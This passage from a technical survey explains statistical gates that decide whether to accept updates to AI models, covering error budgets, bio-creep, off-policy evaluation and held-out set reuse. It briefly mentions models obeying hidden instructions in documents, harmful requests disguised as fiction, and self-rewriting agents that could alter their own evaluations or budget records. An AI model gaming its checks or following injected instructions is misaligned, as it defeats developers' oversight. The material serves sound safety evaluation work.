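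Thomas and colleagues also used two less strict bounds, the ordinary t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. Both needed less data but can exceed the permitted error rate. In a separate simulation with highly skewed numbers, the strict bound was allowed a 5% error rate but made no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size. The strict bound is therefore safe partly because it rejects many policies that the evidence would support.

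Running the procedure repeatedly, so that each accepted policy collected data for the next round, gave better results than a single large batch. Better policies produced more informative data. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories and the less strict bounds, average performance was between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for one batch. Wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6% in Mountain Car and did not occur in the grid world or in a simulation built from a large company's advertising data.

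These low error rates are encouraging but do not confirm the proof. The repeated version kept old test trajectories that also influenced later candidates, which the proof does not allow. The advertising results come from only ten runs of each variant. Even with fresh test data in every round, the guarantee covers one round at a time. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) bounds the probability of at least one wrong acceptance in $k$ rounds by $k\delta$, so long runs need an error budget.

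### Testing for harm as well as reward

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the method to any harm that a user can measure. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function $g$ that is zero or less when a model's behaviour is acceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

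$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \leq 0\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the model that algorithm $a$ produces from it. The steps are the same as before: split the data, choose one candidate, test it, and return "no solution found" if it fails. In an update gate, that result means that the incumbent stays.

The probability in the formula describes the procedure, not a particular model, which either meets the limit or doesn't. If developers repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, at most a share $\delta$ of the runs would return an unacceptable model. Setting $\delta$ to 5% doesn't mean that an accepted model has a 95% chance of being acceptable. Suppose a training method produces 90 bad candidates and 10 good ones, and a gate that tests each on fresh data accepts 5% of the bad and 80% of the good. On average, it accepts 4.5 bad models and 8 good ones, so more than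 a third of the accepted models are bad. A gate works best when the training method already produces mostly good candidates.

In one experiment, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. On average, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions, which had to keep the gap between these average errors within 0.05 grade points with about 95% confidence, avoided this bias. In a related task with five definitions of fairness, only the Seldonian algorithms, of those compared, reliably enforced all five.

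A simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes is closer to an update gate because it started from an existing policy for setting the insulin dose before each meal. The Seldonian algorithm could replace that policy only with high confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. An ordinary algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data. This supports using a gate in addition to a penalty, although the policies were far simpler than a large neural network. The test's statistics do not depend on the size of the model, but finding a candidate that passes may be much harder with a large one.

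### Evaluating a candidate without running it

In many applications, a gate cannot run the candidate and count its mistakes, because running an untested policy may be costly or dangerous (Berducci and Grosu, 2022, *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*). Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the candidate's performance from trajectories that other policies produced. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, added a lower confidence bound to such estimates and used it to test a new policy.

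The usual technique is importance weighting, which counts a past episode more heavily if the candidate would have been more likely to produce it. For an episode with total reward $R$ and $T$ actions, the estimate is

$$\hat\rho = R \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Each fraction is the new policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ divided by the old policy's. If the old policy chose an action half the time and the new one would choose it 80% of the time, the fraction is 1.6. For the alternative action, it is 0.4. The estimate is correct when averaged over many episodes, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take.

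However, the fractions multiply over an episode. If each episode consists of 20 such choices, an episode in which the old policy took the new policy's most likely action every time has a weight of $1.6^{20}$, or about 12,000, while most episodes have weights close to zero. A few episodes then dominate the average. The average squared fraction is 1.36 per choice, so the variance of the weight is $1.36^{20} - 1$, or about 470. As a result, 10,000 old episodes carry roughly as much information as 21 episodes from the candidate itself.

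A smaller change is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy chooses the action 55% of the time instead of 80%, the average squared fraction falls to 1.01, and 10,000 old episodes are about as informative as 8,200 new ones. Small steps therefore help a gate in a second way, because old data are more informative about a candidate that stays close to the policy that collected them.

Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe a lower-variance version that weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices cannot have affected it. They applied off-policy evaluation to systems that choose which advertisement to show a returning visitor. Their training method tended to swing between better and worse policies, so they checked each policy on a validation set inside the training loop and kept track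 of the best one. They used a third set of visitors for the final evaluation, and no visitor appeared in more than one set.

The technique soon becomes impractical for language models because every token is a choice. With the small 50-to-55% shift at each of 500 tokens, 10,000 old answers would provide about as much information as 70 new ones. Developers who only need text can run the candidate on test prompts in a closed environment instead. Off-policy evaluation is more useful where even a trial run would affect patients or customers.

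### Accepting part of a candidate

The gates described so far accept or reject a candidate as a whole. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study policies that can decline to decide individual cases where the evidence is weak, leaving them to a safe default or an expert. The policy makes one decision per person, such as whether to give a treatment. Importance weighting works better in this setting because each weight contains only one fraction.

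Their method splits the data in half. It uses one half to find the policy with the best estimated result and a group of others that it cannot clearly distinguish from the best one. It then makes each policy in the group abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, and uses the other half to choose which of these cautious policies to keep. If the best policy and a close rival both recommend treatment for older patients but disagree about younger ones, the result may be a policy that makes recommendations only for older patients.

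The analysis gives an abstaining policy the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$. With high probability, its shortfall against the best policy that always decides is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d\ln(n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $d$ measures how complex the policies can be, and $\kappa$ is the smallest probability with which the data include either treatment. Apart from the logarithm, ten times as much data makes this limit ten times smaller. Without the bonus, the same improvement takes about a hundred times as much data.

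In an update gate, the incumbent could serve as the default, so a candidate would take over only the cases where it had been shown to do better. This would keep useful learning that would be lost if the candidate were rejected completely. But the fast rate depends on the bonus, which is realistic only if the default does better than a random choice between the two options. Developers would also have to keep both models running and reliably decide which one should answer.

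### Harms too rare to appear in the test

A model can pass every trial in a held-out test and still fail often in deployment. If it fails each independent trial with probability $p$, its probability of passing all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about $3/n$. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests daily.

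| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

These figures use the exact probability of observing no violations. Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 3.9% after 1,000 trials without a violation, about thirteen times the exact bound, so it is a poor choice for rare events. The 200 diabetes trials without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to 1.5%.

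Three million trials may be possible for short answers but not for tasks that take an agent hours. Developers can instead test on prompts chosen to provoke failures, which makes failures more frequent and easier to count. The resulting bound applies to those prompts, and converting it into a rate for ordinary use requires knowing how often such prompts occur.

The grader's mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If an automated judge misses half of all harmful answers and flags none in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a test with three million trials produces about 3,000 false alarms. In *Enmo Safety*, the judge had counted the model as obeying an instruction hidden in a document when its summary only mentioned the instruction. With a corrected judge and new prompts, GPT-5.3-Codex followed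 no hidden instructions.

### When the average hides the worst cases

A candidate can pass a test of average performance while becoming much worse on a few prompts. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) measure the damage on each safety prompt as the change in the model's loss on a desired safe answer. Suppose this loss falls by 0.05 on 980 prompts and rises by 2 on the other 20. The average loss falls by 0.009, which looks like an improvement, even though the safe answer has become about seven times less likely on those 20 prompts.

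Forbidding improvements from cancelling losses does not remove the problem. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that if the average damage may be as high as $\mu$, a share $\alpha$ of prompts can still suffer damage above a threshold $\tau$ whenever $\alpha\tau < \mu$. With an average limit of 0.05 and a threshold of 1, that could be almost 5% of prompts. They therefore propose a chance constraint, which limits the share of prompts that exceed the threshold:

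$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \leq \alpha$$

Here $\Delta\ell_i$ is the damage on prompt $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The method applies this limit during training rather than as a held-out gate. Gradient descent cannot use a count that jumps from 0 to 1, so the method replaces the count with a smooth upper estimate and adjusts each training step to keep that estimate within the limit. In the main experiments, damage may exceed 0.1 on up to 5% of prompts. With these settings, the replacement formula amounts to limiting average damage to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This implies the 5% limit but also restricts small losses that the original constraint would permit.

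They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, and tested them on 700 separate harmful prompts. Before this training, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 35% of the prompts. When the training also taught it to classify the sentiment of film reviews, it gave harmful answers to 55% of the prompts without the constraint and 34% with it. The constraint lowered accuracy on the reviews only from 97% to 96%. It lowered accuracy much more on grade-school maths, from 63% to 27%, while keeping harmful answers at 36% instead of 64%.

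The larger Qwen-3.5-9B shows why developers should check the tail of the harm scores separately, even with this method. After constrained training on the film reviews, its share of harmful answers fell by about 1 point, to 54%. But the 90th percentile of the harm score, the cutoff for the worst tenth of answers, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. This rise is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, so it may be partly chance.

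An update gate can test a chance constraint by counting the prompts that exceed the damage threshold. If at most 5% of prompts may exceed it and the gate set contains 1,000 prompts, the gate should accept the update only if 38 or fewer exceed it. With 39, the test could not rule out a true rate above 5% at the 95% confidence level.

Even this count can hide damage to one kind of request. In an early test of *Enmo Safety* with Claude Haiku 4.5, the overall rate of unsafe answers was 1.8% both without the system and with its evolved version. Hidden instructions had succeeded 8% of the time without the system, and the evolved version stopped them. But harmful requests disguised as fiction went from never succeeding to succeeding 13% of the time, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only about 15 answers. A separate limit for each category would catch such a shift if every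 category had enough prompts. With 20 answers in a category and none of them unsafe, the upper bound on that category's rate of unsafe answers is still 14%.

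## Keeping errors under control over many updates

A model can become much worse over a long run even if every test at the gate is sound. Suppose training proposes 100 candidates, each just bad enough that the rule forbids it, and the gate tests each one on independent data with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. On average, the gate will accept five of them, and the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

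The model can also decline without any false acceptance if the gate compares each update only with the most recently accepted model. With a non-inferiority margin of one point, each update can lose just under a point and still be correctly accepted, so twenty updates can lower the score by nearly 20 points. Stricter testing does not help, because the rule permits these losses.

### Bio-creep

This second problem is well known in drug regulation, where statisticians call it bio-creep. Regulators often require evidence only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is much less effective than the first.

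Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for the same effect in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers install updates without a new review if they followed a protocol agreed in advance, but had not specified what the protocol should require. Feng and colleagues therefore simulated several candidate protocols, running each scenario 50 times. They judged each model by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

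| Policy | Compares the candidate with | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; never updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline | The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | The latest accepted model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | Every accepted model | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the scenario with declining proposals, each proposed model lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Every proposal was acceptable when compared with the model it would replace. Reset accepted about nine of them in 200 rounds, and both measures ended about seven points below their starting values.

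In the other scenario, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline did badly because almost any later model was better than the weak first one, so it accepted 42 updates on average, during declines as well as improvements.

BAC avoided both failures because it compares each candidate with all the models accepted so far. If a gate does this with a single score and a one-point margin, and makes no statistical errors, the current model can never be more than one point below the best model accepted so far. If a language model starts with a harmful-answer rate of 2%, 20 updates with a one-point margin could raise the rate to nearly 22% when the gate compares candidates only with the latest model, but to no more than 3% when it compares them with all accepted models. Developers could also keep comparing with only the latest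 model and shrink the margin to a twentieth of a point, but each test would then need about 400 times as many questions, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision.

BAC keeps additional comparisons from raising the chance of error by making them in a fixed order, from the oldest accepted model to the newest, and stopping at the first one that the candidate fails. A bad candidate can be accepted only if it passes the first comparison that it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error rate of one test. The gate can therefore use the full error rate for each comparison, however many there are.

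BAC also limits bad approvals over time. In the simulations, their expected number in any window of 15 rounds was capped at 0.2. This limit delayed good updates. When a simulated manufacturer kept retraining on a growing dataset, all the updating policies ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 92% if the manufacturer installed every update, 84% with Reset and 82.5% with BAC.

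These error rates assume that the patient population stays broadly the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such tests control errors only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution. Feng and colleagues also simulated proposals that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. BAC accepted some of them and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the model that never changed.

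### An error budget

BAC limits errors within a window. Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM), a method by Wu and colleagues, instead limits the chance of even one false acceptance in a run of any length. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test.

Developers choose an error budget $\delta$, such as 5%, and the gate assigns a part of it, $\alpha_k$, to test $k$ before that test begins. Let $H_k$ mean that the candidate in test $k$ is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ that the gate accepts it. The theorem has two conditions. Whatever has happened earlier in the run, a test must accept a candidate that is no better with probability at most $\alpha_k$. And the levels must add up to at most $\delta$. Then

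$$P\Big(\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \leq \sum_k P(H_k \cap A_k) \leq \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k\Big] \leq \delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of at least one false acceptance. The first step uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The bound holds even when the events depend on each other, which is essential here because each candidate depends on earlier decisions. The second step applies the limit on each test, and the third applies the limit on the total.

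If developers know that a run will contain $K$ tests, they can give each one $\delta/K$. For a run of unknown length, Wu and colleagues suggest

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, neighbouring terms cancel and the levels never add up to more than $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test gets a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. On 1,000 questions, a gate that uses Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed gain of 8.6 points in the first test, 12.4 in the tenth and 15.6 in the hundredth.

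The guarantee depends on counting every test accurately. A test uses its share of the error budget whether it passes, fails or crashes halfway. Restarting the program must not reset the count. If one round produces three candidates and the gate tests them all, that counts as three tests. The candidate must also be unable to change the evaluation code or the record of how much of the budget the gate has used.

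SGM accepts a candidate only if it tests as strictly better than the incumbent, with no margin for losses. If the score and the distribution of questions stay the same, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the incumbent's score never falls during the run. This guarantee rules out bio-creep in the tested score, but it doesn't cover harms that the score doesn't measure. It also doesn't ensure progress, since a gate that rejects every candidate would meet it too.

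### Evidence as a bet

The tests described so far fix the number of questions in advance. If the gate instead checks the result after every few questions and stops as soon as it looks good, the error rate rises, because a useless candidate gets many chances to be ahead by luck. E-values allow the gate to check the result at any time. An e-value measures evidence and is at most 1 on average when the candidate is unacceptable.

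One way to build an e-value is to bet on the candidate. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and gives both models the same questions. Each time exactly one of them is right, it bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its current wealth that the candidate is the one. After $n$ such questions its wealth is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if the candidate was right and −1 if the incumbent was. If the candidate is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so average wealth cannot rise above 1, whenever the gate decides to stop. Suppose it stops on reaching 20. Average wealth is still at most 1, so this can happen in at most one run in 20. A gate that accepts when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore has an error rate of at most $\alpha$, a result known as Ville's inequality.

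With $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. At a 5% level, eight straight wins are enough to accept the candidate. At the tenth level in Wu and colleagues' schedule, wealth must reach 2,200, which takes 19 straight wins.

The size of the bet affects which improvements the gate can find. At $\lambda = 0.5$, one win and one loss leave three quarters of the wealth, so wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% of them is a real improvement but will usually fail the gate. Betting 10% of the wealth lowers the threshold to about 52.5%, but evidence then builds up slowly. Wu and colleagues' gate can divide its initial stake among several bet sizes, and the test stays valid because an average of fair games is also fair.

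*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used the simple version, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a 5% level, to decide whether a language model should keep a change to its prompt. The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models and grade-school maths problems, 40 for the gate and 120 for the audit. In one experiment, the prompt began with a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. A greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher score, kept three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the audit problems. PACE kept only the removal of the harmful instruction in all five runs with each model, and it needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate. A paired test with a fixed number of problems made the same choices, so this experiment doesn't show that betting is more accurate.

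In another experiment, the models gave somewhat random answers and no large improvement was available. The greedy gate still made 13 to 21 useless changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE changed almost nothing. However, PACE improved less than the greedy gate when the harmful instruction was milder. Removing that instruction could add about 18 points, and the greedy gate gained all 18, while PACE gained 14 on average.

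PACE applies the full 5% error limit to each candidate separately, so a run with 100 useless candidates could accept up to five of them on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and reports that correcting for errors across rounds made the test so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

### What the budget changed in practice

Wu and colleagues compared a run-wide budget with a constant 5% level in a task where they knew the true quality of every candidate. The task was to calculate the area under 36 curves with a standard numerical method. Each candidate changed the number of intervals the method used for each curve, and its score was the share of areas within 0.001 of the correct value. Each run had 40 rounds. A quick screen compared the candidate with the incumbent on eight randomly drawn curves, and candidates that did better went on to an e-value test with up to 1,024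 comparisons.

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen and test at 5% each | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen and test with a run-wide budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Each result comes from 2,000 runs, so the true rate behind each zero is probably below 0.2%. The tests prevented many bad updates but needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons as the screen alone. The run-wide budget required more comparisons than the constant 5% level and had no measurable benefit over it. When the researchers required areas to be within 0.0001, the screen alone made no errors, so the tests only added comparisons.

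The budget made a difference in a second simulation, where many candidates had no effect. It reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3.4% and 4.0% at the constant level to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were harmless, though, because the accepted candidates were as good as the incumbent. When gains were small, at most 0.10 per update, the budget also reduced the number of useful updates accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32, and the total improvement to about a quarter.

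There is much less evidence from real weights. In the image-classifier run described earlier, the gate tested the first candidate at a level of 2.5%. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the incumbent was right on 954, which leaves no serious doubt that the candidate was better on that pool of images. The second candidate was tested at 0.83% and failed, but it would also have failed at 5%, so the error budget did not change either decision. Each test took about half a minute, compared with about four hours for all the training.

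This accepted checkpoint is the only weight update that Wu and colleagues still count as certified. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they reported accepted changes in other image-classification and reinforcement-learning experiments, but in the 2026 revision they treat these as exploratory. For two of the tasks, the lower bounds in the original graphs were below zero, so the gate should not have accepted the changes on that evidence. They recalculated the bound for an update in an earlier image-classification run under plausible assumptions, and it was also negative. The changes may have been real improvements, but the published data are not enough to show this.

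### Limiting the share of bad updates

A developer may be willing to accept a few bad updates if most are good. TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, limits what they call the false evolution rate:

$$\text{FER} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

$R$ is the number of accepted updates in the run, and $F$ is the number of those that are unacceptable, meaning they lose at least as much as the margin. FER is the average of $F/R$ over many possible runs. If the gate accepts 20 updates in one run and two are unacceptable, $F/R$ for that run is 10%.

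TRUST also has a budget, $q$, and tests candidates with e-values, but each acceptance makes later tests easier to pass. If $q = 0.30$ is divided equally among 30 rounds, each round gets 0.01. After $R$ acceptances, the test level is $0.01 \times (R+1)$, up to a fixed maximum, so it rises from 1% at the start to 5% after four acceptances.

This is sound because each bad update counts for less as more updates are accepted. After $R$ acceptances, one more bad update can add at most $1/(R+1)$ to the final share of accepted updates that are bad. The chance of accepting it is at most the test level, so on average it adds at most the level divided by $R+1$. The gate deducts this amount from the budget, and total deductions never exceed $q$. The argument holds only if the e-values are valid. When validation questions recur, TRUST makes the e-values valid with a correction whose strength the user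 has to choose.

A language model can also direct more of the budget to candidates that look promising. If its predictions are poor, the gate wastes budget, but the limit on FER still holds. Gao and colleagues tested removing this guidance in only one setting, where the final score was 43.8% without it and 44.9% with it, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

TRUST gates updates to agent harnesses rather than to model weights. Gao and colleagues tested it with two language models on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They ran each of the six combinations five times, for 30 rounds each, using 200 validation examples for the gate and 300 test examples. The table shows averages over the six combinations. Its last column shows the largest fall from any incumbent to a later one.

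| Gate | Gain in test score | Accepted updates with no gain | Largest decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 4.96 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 0.05 points |
| SGM with Hoeffding's inequality | 2.8 points | 0% | 0 points |

The theorem doesn't guarantee the large reduction from 45.59% to 2.78%. With the 10-point margin and 30% budget that Gao and colleagues set, it guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates make the agent at least 10 points worse. That would be far too loose for a safety measure. The table uses a stricter count that includes every accepted update without a gain. Only two of TRUST's 30 runs had any such update, so the data don't show whether its error rate differs from PACE's.

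TRUST's advantage in final score is also modest. It gained an average of 1.2 points more than the greedy gate, which finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted 38% to 60% of the improving candidates, compared with only 11% to 21% for TRUST, but it lost part of its gains to bad updates.

SGM accepted only three updates across all 30 runs with Hoeffding's inequality, and none with a related bound. With 200 examples, Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed gain of more than 17 points for a single test at 5%, and a run-wide error budget raises that threshold. This bound and the small validation set caused much of SGM's failure here. A tighter test could have detected smaller gains with the same error budget.

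### What each guarantee covers

Two other methods for agent harnesses aim for guarantees that cover the whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system that leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its harness and its choice among short strategy instructions. Several gates draw on a fixed error budget, and the gate for harness changes builds on SGM. The theorems behind the gates assume that tasks and evaluations do not depend on the agent, but an agent that rewrites itself can change both. The paper leaves whether the guarantees still hold in that case as an open conjecture.

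Sengupta reports that SEA solved four more software tasks out of 52 with one language model and five more with another. These figures are not evidence for the harness gate, because Sengupta left it out of the software experiments to save time.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Safe Harness, a theory that guarantees a minimum improvement. Under its rule, a candidate must gain enough on tasks the current agent fails and change little on tasks where it succeeds. The gate treats every change on the successes as a possible loss. Suppose that the agent fails 40% of its tasks, that better results on those tasks raise the overall score by 6 points, and that its average score on the other tasks may change by up to 3 points. The worst possible loss is 60% of 3, or 1.8 points, so the update gains at least 4.2 points, minus an allowance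 for measurement error.

If the error probabilities of all the tests total at most 5%, the final agent has at least a 95% probability of beating the first one by at least the sum of these minimum gains, even though later candidates depend on earlier decisions. The theorem requires fresh reference data after each accepted update.

The differences are clearest in a run where all 100 candidates are unacceptable by the method's own standard:

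| Method | What it gates | What the guarantee allows in this run |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | Prompts | Up to 5 acceptances on average |
| BAC | Medical prediction models | Up to 0.2 acceptances on average in any 15 rounds |
| TRUST, with a 30% budget | Agent harnesses | Up to a 30% chance of accepting any |
| SGM, with a 5% budget | Any candidate with a fixed score, including weights | Up to a 5% chance of accepting any |
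| Safe Harness, with a 5% budget | Agent harnesses | Up to a 5% chance of accepting any |
| SEA | Harnesses and strategy choices | No proven limit for the full loop |

In a run with no good candidates, the share of bad updates among those accepted is 100% as soon as the gate accepts one. TRUST's 30% limit on the average share therefore limits the chance of accepting any update to 30%. The method becomes more permissive only when good candidates also pass. This suits a capability score, but for a harm that developers can't tolerate even once, a limit on the chance of any false acceptance is a better match.

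### When the tests become too hard to pass

A gate that keeps lowering its test levels may stop accepting good updates. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their gate would accept a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent, given at most 512 comparisons. They also calculated the highest acceptance rate any valid test could reach with the same data.

| Test | Level | Accepted by their test | Accepted by the best possible test |
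|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 5% | 29% | 73% |
| First in the run | 2.5% | 24% | 62% |
| Second | 0.83% | 15% | 45% |
| Tenth | 0.045% | 5% | 15% |
| Fortieth | 0.003% | 1% | 4% |

By the fortieth test, even an ideal gate would miss this improvement 96% of the time. When an error budget runs out, statisticians call it alpha-death.

Wu and colleagues also prove that some gates must eventually stop accepting updates altogether. Their result has three conditions:

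- The gate sets each level before the test, and the levels add up to at most $\delta$.
- For each test there is a reference distribution, which describes the evidence from a candidate with no advantage, and under it the test passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$. This must hold even when the real candidate is better.
- No set of results is ever more than $C$ times as likely with the real candidate as under the reference distribution, and the same $C$ applies to every test.

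Under these conditions, the probability of accepting candidate $k$ is at most $C\alpha_k$, so the expected number of acceptances in an endless run is at most $C\delta$. Because this number is finite, the gate almost surely accepts only finitely many updates, however good the later candidates are.

If each test uses at most $N$ independent win-or-lose comparisons, $C$ can be $2^N$. With ten comparisons and a 5% budget, the gate accepts at most 51 updates on average. With 512 comparisons, the limit has 153 digits, which is too large to matter in practice, so the falling acceptance rates in the table are a more useful warning.

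The gates in this section avoid alpha-death in different ways, and each has a drawback. BAC recovers its error budget when old tests leave the 15-round window, so errors can accumulate over a longer run. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic approval cannot both control errors indefinitely and allow fast learning, and they suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years. TRUST can raise its significance levels again when it accepts updates, but the levels stay low if early candidates fail.

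A rule can also block progress for reasons unrelated to its budget. Cai and colleagues show that their rule cannot approve anything once the agent's score reaches a ceiling of

$$1 - (1-Z)d - \varepsilon$$

where $Z$ is the agent's failure rate, $d$ is the permitted change on tasks where it succeeds, and $\varepsilon$ is the total allowance for measurement error. With $Z$ and $d$ at 5% and $\varepsilon$ at 2%, the ceiling is about 93%. An agent that already scores 95% is stuck, because the remaining failures are too few to outweigh the losses that the rule assumes. Measuring each candidate's actual losses on those tasks, instead of assuming the worst, raises the ceiling.

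Sometimes the gate rejects every proposal in a round because none is good enough. If 2% of proposals would be good enough, a pool of 20 contains at least one only about a third of the time, and changing the test can't help in the other rounds. Cai and colleagues suggest evaluating additional proposals to estimate the percentage that are good enough before loosening the gate.

If good candidates are failing for lack of evidence, developers can use more questions in later tests, which takes the gate outside the conditions of the finite-acceptance result. The increase is moderate. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of questions that guarantees an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of $\mu$ is

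$$n = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln 5}\right)^2$$

A gain of 10 points requires about 1,800 questions for a single test at 5%. Under the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, it requires about 3,300 for the tenth test, 4,500 for the hundredth and 5,800 for the thousandth. The number of questions grows much faster when gains shrink than when tests are added. If gains fall from 10 points to 1 during training, each test needs 100 times as many questions, so the hundredth would need about 450,000.

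## What happens when the same held-out set is used again

Fresh questions for every test soon become expensive, so developers often use one gate set for a whole run. The error budget depends on each test keeping its stated error rate whatever happened earlier, and reusing the set breaks this condition. If earlier results on the same questions have influenced a candidate, its score on those questions tends to be too high.

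Training takes no gradient on the gate set, but the accept and reject decisions still carry information about it. Suppose a gate set of maths problems happens to contain unusually many geometry questions. A candidate trained on extra geometry passes and one trained on extra algebra fails, so the developers add more geometry to the training data. After several such rounds, the model does better on this gate set than on maths in general. This can happen even if nobody looks at the results, because the gate keeps the updates that do well on its questions and later training builds on them.

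Reusing a held-out set can lead to adaptive overfitting. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists several common causes, including tuning a model's settings on held-out data, using those data to decide when to stop training, and making choices after seeing earlier results.

### Counting the possible histories

If the proposer (the training process and whoever steers it) learns only whether each candidate passed, it can adapt to the gate set only to a limited extent. To calculate the limit, hold everything else that affects the candidates constant, such as the training data and the random numbers. There is then only one possible first candidate. The second has two possible versions, depending on whether the first passed, and the third has four. Over $s$ tests, the number of possible candidates is

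$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{s-1} = 2^s - 1$$

The gate will test only $s$ of them, but all of them are determined before anyone looks at the gate set. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each one. For scores between 0 and 1, the chance that a given model's measured score exceeds its true score by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. By the union bound, the chance that this happens to any of $N$ possible candidates is at most $N$ times as large. Setting that equal to the permitted error $\delta$ gives

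$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, show that the uncertainty grows much less if the run stops after a small number of acceptances, $k$. Most histories then consist almost entirely of rejections, and there are far fewer of them. An exact count gives

$$N = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{s}{j}$$

The table shows the uncertainty for 10,000 questions and a 5% error probability.

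| Use of the gate set | Possible candidates | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 100 candidates chosen in advance | 100 | 1.9 points |
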